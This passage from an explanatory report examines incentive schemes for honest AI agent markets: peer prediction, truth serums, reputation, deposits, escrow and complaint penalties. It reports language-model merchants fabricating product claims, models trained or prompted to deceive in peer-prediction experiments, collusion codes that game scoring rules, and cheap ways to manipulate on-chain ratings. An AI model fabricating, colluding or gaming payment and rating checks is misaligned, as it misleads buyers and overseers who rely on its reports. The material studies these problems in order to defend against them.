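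Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is each agent's best choice under these conditions:

- The buyer and the agents agree on how common good datasets are and how accurate the signals are.
- Once the state is given, one agent's errors say nothing about another's.
- Different signals lead to different forecasts of the peer's report.
- Agents care only about their average payment.
- Each agent expects its peer to be honest.

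A payment rule can easily break the third condition. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), a team of AI agents designed payments for honest grading, but their scheme scored each grader on a number that did not depend on what that grader had observed. Such a score cannot reward honesty, and the system's own reviewer rejected the scheme.

Miller and colleagues show that a buyer can overcome a seller's outside interests, or its reluctance to do the work, by scaling up the payments. In the example, a lie costs the seller only 0.012 on average, so if the seller would gain 20 elsewhere by lying, the buyer has to multiply the scores by about 1,700. Making it worthwhile for the seller to spend 20 on getting the signal takes a multiplier of about 4,460, compared with 1,150 if the buyer could observe the state and score a probability against it. The buyer can subtract a fixed amount to keep the average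 payment low, but an agent's payment for reporting "high" would still vary by about 1,440 depending on its peer's report.

The agents also have to report without seeing each other's answers. If they report in sequence and the buyer scores each against the next, the last agent has no reason to be honest because nobody comes after it. The agent before it then has no honest peer to be scored against, so it has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring agents in a ring. With ten agents, for example, the buyer could score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and keep all three reports secret until the last one arrives.

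### The Bayesian truth serum

The buyer in this scheme has to know how common good datasets are and how accurate the signals are. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets what it needs from the agents. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. It earns one score for each:

- The answer score is ln(actual share / predicted share) for the answer it gave. The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions.
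- The prediction score is highest when the agent's predicted shares match the actual ones.

The answer score rewards answers that are more common than the group expected. In a large group of honest agents, 70% see "high" if the dataset is good and 30% do if it is bad. Agents that saw "high" predict that 66% of the group will say "high", and agents that saw "low" predict 55%. This leads to the following answer scores:

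| | Dataset is good | Dataset is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "high" | 0.11 | −0.66 |
| Answer "low" | −0.20 | 0.53 |

An agent that saw "low" thinks the dataset is good with probability 0.63. It expects to score 0.07 by answering "low" and −0.17 by answering "high", so it tells the truth even though it expects to be in the minority. Its signal makes it think "low" is more common than the rest of the group expects.

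The serum still requires the agents to start with the same beliefs, though the buyer doesn't need to know them. Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group, but a later version of the serum for yes-or-no questions works with as few as three agents.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The Bayesian truth serum scores heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented ones, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims.

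### Comparing answers across many questions

A buyer with many similar questions needs neither the prior knowledge nor the predictions. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* notes that using many similar questions is now the most common way to make uninformative reports unprofitable. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, the buyer pays an agent 1 if its answer matches its peer's answer to the same question, and deducts 1 if it matches the peer's answer to a different, randomly chosen question.

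An agent that saw "low" expects its peer to have answered "low" with probability 0.447 on the same question and 0.38 on a different one. It therefore expects to earn 0.067 by answering "low" and to lose 0.067 by answering "high". Averaged over both signals, honest agents earn about 0.05 per question. Two agents that always say "high" earn nothing, because their answers match across different questions as often as they match on the same question.

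This works only if the questions are alike. If the agents knew that one batch of datasets was mostly good and another mostly bad, they could predict each other's answers from the batch without examining any of the datasets.

### How agents can agree without the truth

These schemes usually have other stable outcomes besides honesty. Under the rule of Miller and colleagues, two agents that always report "high" each earn 0.885, while two honest agents average 0.767 each and also have to do the work. An agent in the first pair would not gain by becoming honest if the other did not. The comparison across questions removes this particular temptation because it pays nothing for constant answers.

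Colluding agents can get around it with a code. Suppose they agree to say "high" on odd-numbered questions and "low" on even-numbered ones. They match on every shared question and on half of the others, so they earn 0.5 per question, about ten times what honest agents earn. The buyer can defeat this code by giving each agent the questions in a different order. Lehmann describes similar precautions in an early image-labelling game, which matched players at random and banned some words. Neither step stops a code based on the question itself, such as whether the dataset's description has an odd number of words.

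Agents may not even need to agree on a code in advance if they can all see the same obvious cue. If half the datasets have polished documentation, agents that report "high" for those and "low" for the rest also earn 0.5. An agent that expects the others to do this has good reason to do the same, and it avoids the work of examining the data.

The buyer's best protection is to check a few reports. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules still reward honesty when the buyer can verify only some of them. A buyer that can check one dataset in 20 could pay only for the reports it checks and multiply each payment by 20, which gives a seller the same average incentive as checking every report. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* cites 2016 work in which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that a buyer with limited access to the truth often does better with such checks alone, without peer prediction.

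Disagreement about the starting beliefs can also make an agent lie, even if its peer is honest. Suppose the buyer thinks 80% of datasets are good, but an agent thinks only half are. After seeing "high", the agent expects its peer to report "high" with probability 0.58. The buyer would turn the agent's report of "high" into a forecast of 0.66 for the same event, and a report of "low" into 0.55. Because 0.55 is closer to 0.58, the agent reports "low".

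Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the starting beliefs from past reports, or letting agents state their own before they examine the product. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, prove that a large and varied group also approximately solves the problem, because no lie works well against everyone's beliefs at once. The group may have to be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, agents' probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and learning one agent's answer changes the probability of another's by at most the same factor. By their formula, it then takes about 1,500 agents and as many judges to be 95% sure that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Free-text answers require far more.

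Tests with people haven't shown how much these problems matter in practice. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful, mainly because most are too complicated to explain to participants. One of the better results comes from a trial with 1,284 forecasters, in which those paid for how well they predicted an expert group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. But the organisers paid the experts according to the real outcomes, so the scheme still relied on observing the truth.

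Complexity may be less of an obstacle for software agents, since an operator can give them the formula or train them on the payments. But they still have to act on the formula, and the GPT-5.1 buyers in the credence-goods market did not manage a simpler calculation.

### Agents built on one model

Two agents with different names may run on the same language model. If the model misreads a certain kind of dataset, both will make the same mistake, even if they are honest and never communicate. This violates the condition that different agents' errors are independent.

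In the extreme case, two agents always get the same signal, which is right only 70% of the time. In the comparison across questions, each earns 0.47 per question, nine times as much as two independent agents of the same accuracy. The payment rule treats a shared error the same as a shared observation of the truth.

Such a rule can also drive out better sellers. An agent that uses a different model and is right 90% of the time earns only 0.10 when the buyer pairs it with one of these copies, about a fifth of what the copies earn when paired with each other. A seller therefore maximises its income by using whichever model is most common.

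The buyer will also be too confident in the answers. If two independent agents report "low", the probability that the dataset is good falls from 80% to 42%. If the agents are copies, the second report adds nothing, so the probability falls only to 63%. A buyer that mistakes the copies for independent agents would reject a dataset that is probably good.

Where real agents fall between these extremes depends on their prompts, tools and data as well as their models. A buyer can reduce the problem by pairing agents that run on different models, but it often has to trust sellers to say truthfully which models they use. Different models may also make the same errors if their developers trained them on the same text.

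Choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted can sometimes correct a mistaken majority. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg is more popular than predicted. MIT News reported that this method, developed by Prelec and colleagues, made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote among people. The method needs a minority that knows better, which a group of identical agents lacks.

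### Self-resolving prediction markets

Peer prediction can also take the form of a market in which the last forecast stands in for the outcome. In the design proposed in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*:

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has some private information, and replaces the market's probability with its own.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
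3. The last agent's forecast, r, becomes the reference. Most earlier agents earn r × ln(new/old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)), where "old" is the forecast they replaced and "new" is their own.
4. The last k agents, including the reference agent, get a flat fee.

For example, an agent that moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.09 if it ends at 50%.

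The gap of k agents between an agent and its judge stops the agent from misleading that judge. Suppose an agent's evidence points to 49%, but different evidence could have led it to 99%. If the next agent is the judge and knows almost nothing else, it will believe whichever number the first agent reports. Reporting 99% then scores about 0.64 more than reporting 49%, because a forecast that matches the judge's scores higher when both are confident. If the judge has also seen forecasts from enough other well-informed agents, one false report has little effect on its estimate.

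The number of agents this takes depends heavily on how accurate their signals are. By the paper's formula, six agents are enough to guarantee honesty if every signal is 70% accurate, and about 1,500 are enough if accuracy ranges from 55% to 90%. These are upper limits, so fewer may be enough in practice.

Under the following assumptions, the paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium:

- Agents are rational, want to maximise their average payment, and share the same starting beliefs.
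- Each signal leads to a different probability, so later agents can work out what earlier ones saw.
- Once the outcome is given, agents' signals are independent.
- Every agent has at least a minimum amount of information, and no signal is conclusive.

Agents built on the same model would violate the third assumption. They would also defeat the purpose of the gap, because later agents that add no new evidence cannot correct an early error.

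As in other schemes, agents can all repeat an uninformative forecast, but here everyone after the first earns nothing from the score by doing so. Using one fixed judge also matters, because if the sponsor instead judged each forecast by the one two places later, agents could alternate between 0% and 100% and each earn an unlimited amount.

Critics of markets that settle at their own price object that nothing makes the price match the facts. *Self-resolving*, an unsigned comment on such markets, compares them to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what others will choose. *Mantic Monday* gives the example of forecasters who converge on 1,000 only because it is a round number.

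The objection also applies partly to the newer design. In the ordinary market described earlier, with b at 100, pushing an accurate price from 0.70 to 0.75 cost a manipulator 0.64, which a trader could earn by moving the price back. In a self-resolving market, the result depends on what later agents believe. If they accept 0.75 and the market ends there, the manipulator gains 0.62 and a trader that tried to correct the price loses 0.62. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but an agent that expects others to follow the manipulator has a reason to follow too.

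The flat fee adds another weakness. If the sponsor wants six agents on a flat fee and an average of 20 whose pay depends on their forecasts, it ends the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast, so every agent has a 21% chance of earning the same amount whatever it reports. An agent with an outside interest in the price therefore has less to lose by lying. Agents also have less reason to do research, and the paper's model doesn't include the cost of research.

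Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* is more optimistic, concluding that such markets could match the accuracy of ordinary ones. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* contains no experiments but calls for some. Meanwhile, a sponsor could tie markets back to the facts by placing trusted agents at the end of the market, as that paper suggests, or by settling a random share of markets on outside evidence, as the unsigned comment proposes.

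### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The answers they score are explanations of several hundred words, which rarely match exactly, so they measure how much one answer helps to predict another:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to write the answer it wrote.
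3. The expert makes the same estimate after reading another participant's answer (the source).
4. The source earns ln(probability after reading / probability before).
5. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores.

A source that triples the probability of the target's answer earns ln 3, or about 1.1. The expert also sees both participants' answers to a few earlier questions, so it can learn how the answers relate without knowing which are correct.

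The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The researchers first lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

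Direct judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and on the whole it resisted deception better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself, so its predictions depend more on the source's answer. A misleading answer therefore harms the prediction more and earns a lower score.

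The pattern is uneven, however. With 7-billion-parameter participants, a 1.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest participant above the deceptive one on 77% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. A buyer would have to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

The method is also better at detecting deception than at finding correct answers. The table shows how strongly an answer's score correlates with whether it was correct, for experts and judges of different sizes.

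| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. Correlations with a yes-or-no result are usually low. The correlations between average scores and accuracy across subjects were higher, at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.50 overall. But the correlation was about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, the group that would include an agent that sells facts.

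Participants that deceive together can also outscore honest ones. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, they did so once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. With that smaller expert, a participant that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score, even when most of the others were deceptive.

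Because many of the experiments used copies of one model, the honest answers might have scored well only because they resembled each other. Qiu and colleagues tested this with honest and deceptive versions of models from three developers and found a similar pattern, so resemblance alone is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show what happens when all the models honestly make the same mistake.

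These experiments used old models, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, appeared only in a test of whether stronger models score higher. None of the models sold anything, and most of the deceptive ones lied because a prompt told them to. The experiments therefore show that the scores can often detect a liar, but not whether sellers would become honest if their income depended on the scores.

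## When reputation keeps a seller honest

A buyer that cannot score a report, or afford a second one to compare it with, can still switch to another seller if the first turns out to be bad. This threat keeps a seller honest only if future sales are worth more to it than what it gains by cheating now.

### What future sales are worth

Suppose a seller produces one 80% signal per period at a cost of 20 and sells it for the full 30 it is worth, so it earns 10 a period. It could instead flip a coin and keep the whole 30, but buyers would find out and never return. Let δ, the discount factor, be what 1 earned next period is worth to the seller today. It is below 1 because the seller prefers money sooner and because the business may end for other reasons. Honest sales are then worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

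10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, or δ ≥ 2/3.

With a discount factor of 0.9, honest sales are worth 100, so the seller does the work, but if the discount factor is 0.5, they are worth only 20 and the seller flips the coin.

This assumes that buyers detect dishonesty within one period. If they need L periods, the seller can sell coin flips for that long before losing its business, and honesty pays only if δᴸ ≥ 2/3. A seller of daily forecasts about events 90 days away would need a discount factor of at least 0.9955 per day.

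It also assumes that the outcome always exposes a cheat, but a coin flip is right half the time and the 80% signal is wrong a fifth of the time. Suppose a buyer leaves after the first wrong forecast. An honest seller makes five sales on average and earns 50, while a seller of coin flips makes two and earns 60, so even a perfectly patient seller would cheat this buyer. If the buyer judges ten forecasts at a time and requires seven correct ones, an honest seller lasts about eight batches on average and earns about 830, while a seller of coin flips lasts 1.2 batches and earns about 360.

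Reputation can also fail if everyone knows when trade will end. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* makes this argument about its 16-round markets. A seller has nothing to protect in round 16, so buyers expect it to cheat then, whatever it has done before. A good record is therefore worth nothing in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real sellers rarely know which sale will be their last, but they may still get worse towards the end. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left.

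### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If a new name is free and buyers pay newcomers the full price, a seller can sell a coin flip for 30 in every period. This is worth 30/(1 − δ), three times as much as honesty at any discount factor δ, so reputation does not deter the seller from cheating.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when players can easily take new names, newcomers have to accept a disadvantage, even if they are honest. In the paper's model, players meet in random pairs and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheaters get nothing, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everybody can see what each name has done. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous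 round and cooperate with everyone else, so nobody cheats on purpose.

If names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large group a single malicious player or accidental error would then end cooperation for everyone. A convention that better withstands malice and mistakes is for newcomers to pay their dues by accepting that established players will sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the group is large and occasional mistakes are unavoidable. If a tenth of the players leave each period and newcomers replace them, the average payoff under this convention is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated.

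In a market for forecasts, newcomers could pay dues by charging less. A seller that flips a coin saves 20 now, so to deter this, starting again next period must cost it at least 20/δ. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, this is about 22.20, and a newcomer can charge at most 7.80 for its first forecast. An honest newcomer loses 12.20 on that sale and needs two more sales at the full price to recover the loss, so a seller that expects to make only one or two sales won't enter the market. Buyers also have to keep to the low price. This may be difficult, because if the dues keep newcomers honest, a newcomer's forecast is worth 30 and rival buyers have a reason to offer more.

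An entry fee would also work, but its effect depends on how much money a seller has. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, some players value money at a hundredth of what others do. A fee would have to be at least 100 to stop the richer players from cheating, but the poorer ones expect to gain at most 10 from taking part. Similarly, a fee that stops a seller of expensive forecasts from cheating would exclude a seller that charges a cent.

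Friedman and Resnick therefore propose a certificate that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a new name without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players can tell that the owner has no second certificate, but not who the owner is. Newcomers with a certificate don't need to pay dues, because a cheat that abandons its certified name can only return under an uncertified one. In a market of AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify principals, because one principal can run thousands of agents.

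Sellers can also sell their names. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to stay honest until it leaves the market. This could help with ERC-8004 identities, which are transferable. But Tadelis also found that good sellers' names can pass to worse sellers, and then buyers learn less from the record about the current seller.

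### Cashing in a good reputation

A seller that starts again under a new name usually loses something, and it loses more if its old reputation was good. Gatta and colleagues model this with two measures, each running from 0 to 1. The reputation level, F, is how good the seller's ratings are, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports them. A perfect score from three ratings has a high level and a low maturity. Together, F and M determine how much business the seller gets, which in the simulations is √(F × M) times the maximum.

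In each period the seller has two options:

- **Continue honestly.** It earns a fee on its business and decides how much to spend on quality. Better quality leads to better ratings and more business later.
- **Cash out.** It takes a large share of the money clients have entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

In the baseline simulation, the fee is 6% of the business and cashing out yields 70% of the business, minus a fixed cost equal to 5% of the maximum business. The table uses the paper's formulas with these values, assuming that the maximum is $100 per period, reputation changes very slowly, and the discount factor is 0.9. The deposit is a share of the business, and locking it up costs the seller 3% of the deposit per period.

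| Business per period | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of cashing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | None | $24.00 | $23.50 |
| $100 | None | $60.00 | $65.50 |
| $40 | 10% | $22.80 | $19.50 |
| $100 | 10% | $57.00 | $55.50 |

Without a deposit, the smaller seller stays honest and the larger one cashes out. The switch comes at about $45 of business per period.

A better reputation raises both the fees a seller can expect and the amount it can take today. For each dollar of business, the seller can take θ once or earn a fee f in every period, which is worth f/(1 − δ). If θ is larger than f/(1 − δ), the temptation to cash out grows with reputation. In the example, θ is 0.70 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the fees are worth 0.06/0.1, or 0.60. If δ were 0.95, the fees would be worth 1.20, so a better reputation would make the seller more reliable.

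A buyer that trusts high ratings may therefore be dealing with the sellers that have the most to gain from cashing out. *AgentValve* points out that a reputation score does not limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. The buyer can cap what it pays any one seller in advance. A dishonest forecaster can usually take only those advance payments, unless it also holds bets that a false report would make more valuable.

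Gatta and colleagues also use simulations to compare sellers that have to start again after cashing out with sellers that keep their name and part of their reputation. Cashing out was generally worthwhile in more situations for sellers that could keep part of their reputation. Free new names can still do harm, because a seller that can choose will take whichever option loses less. If a new name is easy to get, that limits how severely buyers can punish the old one.

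The model assumes that a seller always loses its reputation when it cheats its clients for a quick profit. This assumption fits a seller that steals its clients' money better than one that secretly sells random yes-or-no guesses, because half of those guesses turn out to be right.

### What deposits add and what they cost

If sellers can return for free at the full price, a deposit has to provide the whole deterrent. Flipping a coin saves the seller 20 on each forecast. If the seller then loses a deposit S with probability d, honesty pays if

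d × S ≥ 20.

The condition is the same as the earlier one for a penalty on a data seller, except that the seller puts up the money before the sale. Blockchain markets call this deposit a stake and call taking it away slashing. If buyers catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to be at least 200, nearly seven times the price of the forecast. If the seller could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere, locking it up for six months costs the seller 5, which is half its profit.

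A wrong forecast is a poor reason to take a seller's deposit. If the seller lost its deposit after every wrong forecast, a coin flipper would lose it 50% of the time and an honest seller 20% of the time. To deter coin flipping, the deposit would have to be at least 20/0.3, or about 67. An honest seller would then lose 13 on average, more than the 10 it earns, so it would have to raise its price.

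In the example from Gatta and colleagues, a 10% deposit is enough to keep the larger seller honest, but it lowers the value of its honest business from $60 to $57. A larger deposit can make cashing out more tempting for sellers with a lot of business if locking it up costs more than 1 − δ per period. A seller can lose the deposit only once, but it pays the cost of locking it up in every period it stays honest, and above that rate these costs add up to more than the deposit. For slowly changing reputations, Gatta and colleagues prove that this effect never turns an honest seller into a cheat, provided the cost rate is below the fee rate. They suspect that it could if deposits were large enough to use up the fees.

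Larger deposits also lead honest sellers to spend less on quality, because extra business is less profitable when it requires an extra deposit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cashing out. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the cost to honest sellers. A seller with a long record spends more on quality, but one with an already high rating spends less, because further improvement would bring in less new business.

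Some evidence suggests that deposits work for information as well as goods. Lei and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people who could back their messages with a deposit shared more true information and less false information. Recipients also judged the backed messages to be more accurate.

### Escrow and the evaluator

Someone has to decide whether a seller loses its deposit, and whether it receives a payment held in escrow. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) leaves the payment decision to an evaluator that the client names when it creates the job. The seller submits a reference to its work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. If the evaluator hasn't approved or rejected the work by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

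After locking up the money, the client cannot take it back on its own, and the provider cannot collect it simply by delivering something. But both depend on the evaluator, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, with no appeal.

A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians describes two ways to cheat. A provider that secretly controls the evaluator can approve its own empty work, and the blockchain then records a normal completed job, with no sign that the client lost money. A client can also act as its own evaluator, which the proposal allows, and reject good work to get a refund. This is especially tempting when the work is information, such as a forecast, because the client can still use it after rejecting it. The provider then faces the problem Arrow described, even though the client deposited the money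 in advance.

An independent evaluator can take a bribe. Crapis and colleagues suggest that evaluators of valuable jobs should have a reputation or a deposit of their own, but the same conditions then apply to the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator earns 1 per job and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future fees are worth only 9, while a provider that has done no work would pay up to 30 for its approval. The forum contributor suggests checking whether the evaluator and provider are independent and letting an arbitrator review disputed decisions. The arbitrator would also need a reason to be honest, though it would only need to review the disputed jobs.

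The proposal also allows a program to act as the evaluator. For a forecast, the program could compare the report with the recorded outcome. The deadline would have to fall after the event, because otherwise the client would get its money back and keep the forecast.

### Penalties based on complaints

A platform can lower a seller's rating when buyers complain, rather than rely on an evaluator for each sale. But some complaints are mistaken, and some buyers never realise that a seller misled them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty called CARP for this situation. They tested it on product listings, not on the sale of information.

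The simulated market used real catalogues with 793,678 products from 3,350 brands. The merchants were played by Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old language models. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and wrote a listing. A claim counted as a fabrication if the full catalogue entry did not support it.

Yang and colleagues first tried telling the merchants to be honest. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of listings still contained fabrications, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. But the pressure came from instructions that conflicted with honesty. One told merchants that beating competitors was their only objective, and the other told them to match whatever features their rivals advertised and ignore generic disclaimers. The figures therefore show which instruction the models put first, not how often they would lie because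 of competition alone. Among six ways of asking for honesty, a warning that complaints would damage the merchant's reputation worked best, but only for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still fabricated 48% and 43% of the time.

Fabrication also won customers. Language-model buyers, who had no way to check the claims, preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

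CARP lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The terms work as follows:

- D is the share of buyers who complain.
- τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain, and τ is 7.5%.
- The maximum with zero means that a merchant with fewer complaints than the allowance pays no penalty.
- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and λ determines how much harsher the penalty is for trusted merchants. It is about 3.6, so a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none for the same complaint rate.
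- c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Suppose c is 1 and 17.5% of buyers complain, ten percentage points above the allowance. A merchant with five stars loses 2.3 stars, or 0.46 of the scale, and one with two and a half stars loses 1.4 stars. Reputation also recovers a little each round.

The penalty multiplier is higher for trusted merchants because Yang and colleagues assume that their customers are less suspicious and so complain less often when misled. The higher multiplier is meant to offset this, but the allowance prevents it from doing so fully. Suppose half the buyers are misled, and 92% of those misled complain if the merchant has no reputation, compared with 20% if it has a perfect one. Including mistaken complaints, the complaint rates are 48.5% and 12.5%. With c at 1, the penalties are 0.41 and 0.23, so the trusted merchant is still penalized less.

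### What made the merchants more honest

Along with the penalty, Yang and colleagues added a note to the merchant's prompt after its reputation fell. The note said the merchant's last listing change was hurting its reputation and sales and told it to reverse that change, but did not mention honesty. In a version with memory, the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds and warned against making the change again.

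The researchers ran four versions of the market to separate the effects of the penalty from those of the note. The placebo was a note of similar length, added at the same times, containing only a request that the merchant review how it organised and worded its listings.

| Version | Complaints lower reputation | Note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Placebo |
| C | Yes | Placebo |
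| D | Yes | Reverse the last change |

The merchants fabricated about equally often in A, B and C. In D, with memory, the rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones. Without memory, the merchants went back to fabricating whenever their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite show that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than just following an instruction, as they conclude. Losing reputation had almost no effect by itself, and the note that did have an effect told the merchants what to do. A fifth version, with the note but no real loss, would have shown how many merchants just obeyed the note. The platform also cannot add the note, because the seller's operator controls the prompt. But an operator whose agent is losing sales would have a reason to add it,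 and newer models may make the connection without help.

The allowance for mistaken complaints has clearer benefits. With CARP, honest merchants kept all their sales. Without the allowance they kept 89%, and under four other ways of penalising complaints they kept 91 to 96%. Yang and colleagues tested all the policies on merchants that had received the note. CARP had the best overall result for each model, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales.

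The researchers also told merchants about the allowance and asked them to fabricate as much as they could without exceeding it. The merchants misjudged how much they could fabricate. They fabricated 47 to 77% of their added claims and lost reputation, but still misled 24 to 35% of buyers. A merchant that used the allowance exactly would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

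These results depend on several choices by the designers:

- They chose how quickly complaints fall as reputation rises, which determines λ. A real platform could not learn this from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled.
- A platform that doesn't know how common mistaken complaints are has to estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints. This works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group, but most of the merchants in the honesty tests fabricated.
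- Merchants do not collude or return under new names.

The allowance also protects small sellers less well. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest seller with 20 customers has about a 26% chance of getting two or more complaints and exceeding the limit.

### Whether buyers of information would complain

A wrong forecast gives a buyer much weaker grounds for complaint than a "waterproof" coat that leaks in the first heavy rain, because even an honest seller's forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose buyers complain about every wrong forecast. An honest seller of the 80% signal gets complaints from 20% of its buyers, and a seller of coin flips gets them from 50%. If the platform again allows one and a half times the honest rate, the limit is 30%. A seller can then flip a coin for a third of its forecasts without penalty, because its complaint rate is ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 50% = 30%. Measuring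 that rate reliably also takes many forecasts, and the complaints may arrive months after the sale.

Complaints about wrong forecasts would not reveal exaggeration. A seller that believes an event is 80% likely but reports 95% is wrong as often as an honest seller with the same belief, so it gets no more complaints, even if the exaggeration leads its buyers to bet too much. A proper scoring rule would penalise this, but the platform would need to record the outcomes.

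A buyer also cannot complain about an omission it doesn't know about. It would rarely complain about credence goods either, such as advice not to sign a contract, because it can't judge their quality even after buying them. A seller could advise against every contract without reading any of them and still keep a perfect record.

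## Fake identities, ratings and payments in working agent markets

Ratings and complaints are only informative if the sellers, reviewers and customers are separate parties. On a blockchain, anyone can open as many accounts as they like, and one program can run them all. When one party controls many accounts and presents them as independent, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. The party can pose as:

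- **Many sellers.** Suppose a buyer starts at even odds and hears "good" from three sellers, each right 80% of the time. If they are independent, the probability of the good state rises to about 98%. If they are one seller under three names, it is only 80%. Separate names also stop complaints about one from affecting the others.
- **Many reviewers.** A seller can praise itself or give a rival bad ratings. ERC-8004 blocks an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account.
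- **Many customers.** A seller can pay itself to look popular, which helps if buyers or investors go by the number of sales.

### Ratings on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from late January to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
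| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving a rating past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the services as live, but an agent's file only had to list a service for the agent to be classified as having one, so fewer may work. An empty registration isn't necessarily suspicious, because some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to users.

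Manipulating a rating is cheap because the registry's summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single new rating can move the average to any target τ:

new rating = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. If ratings could not exceed 100, an attacker would need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100 to raise the average of an agent with n ratings from m to τ. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent would need only one, so the attack would cost a single blockchain fee.

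Xiong and colleagues compare the cost on Base with the payments they could trace to each paid agent. The median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost. An attacker would not gain all of that revenue, but would break even by gaining just 0.4% of it. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings, and buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, but to do that they need to know which reviewers are independent.

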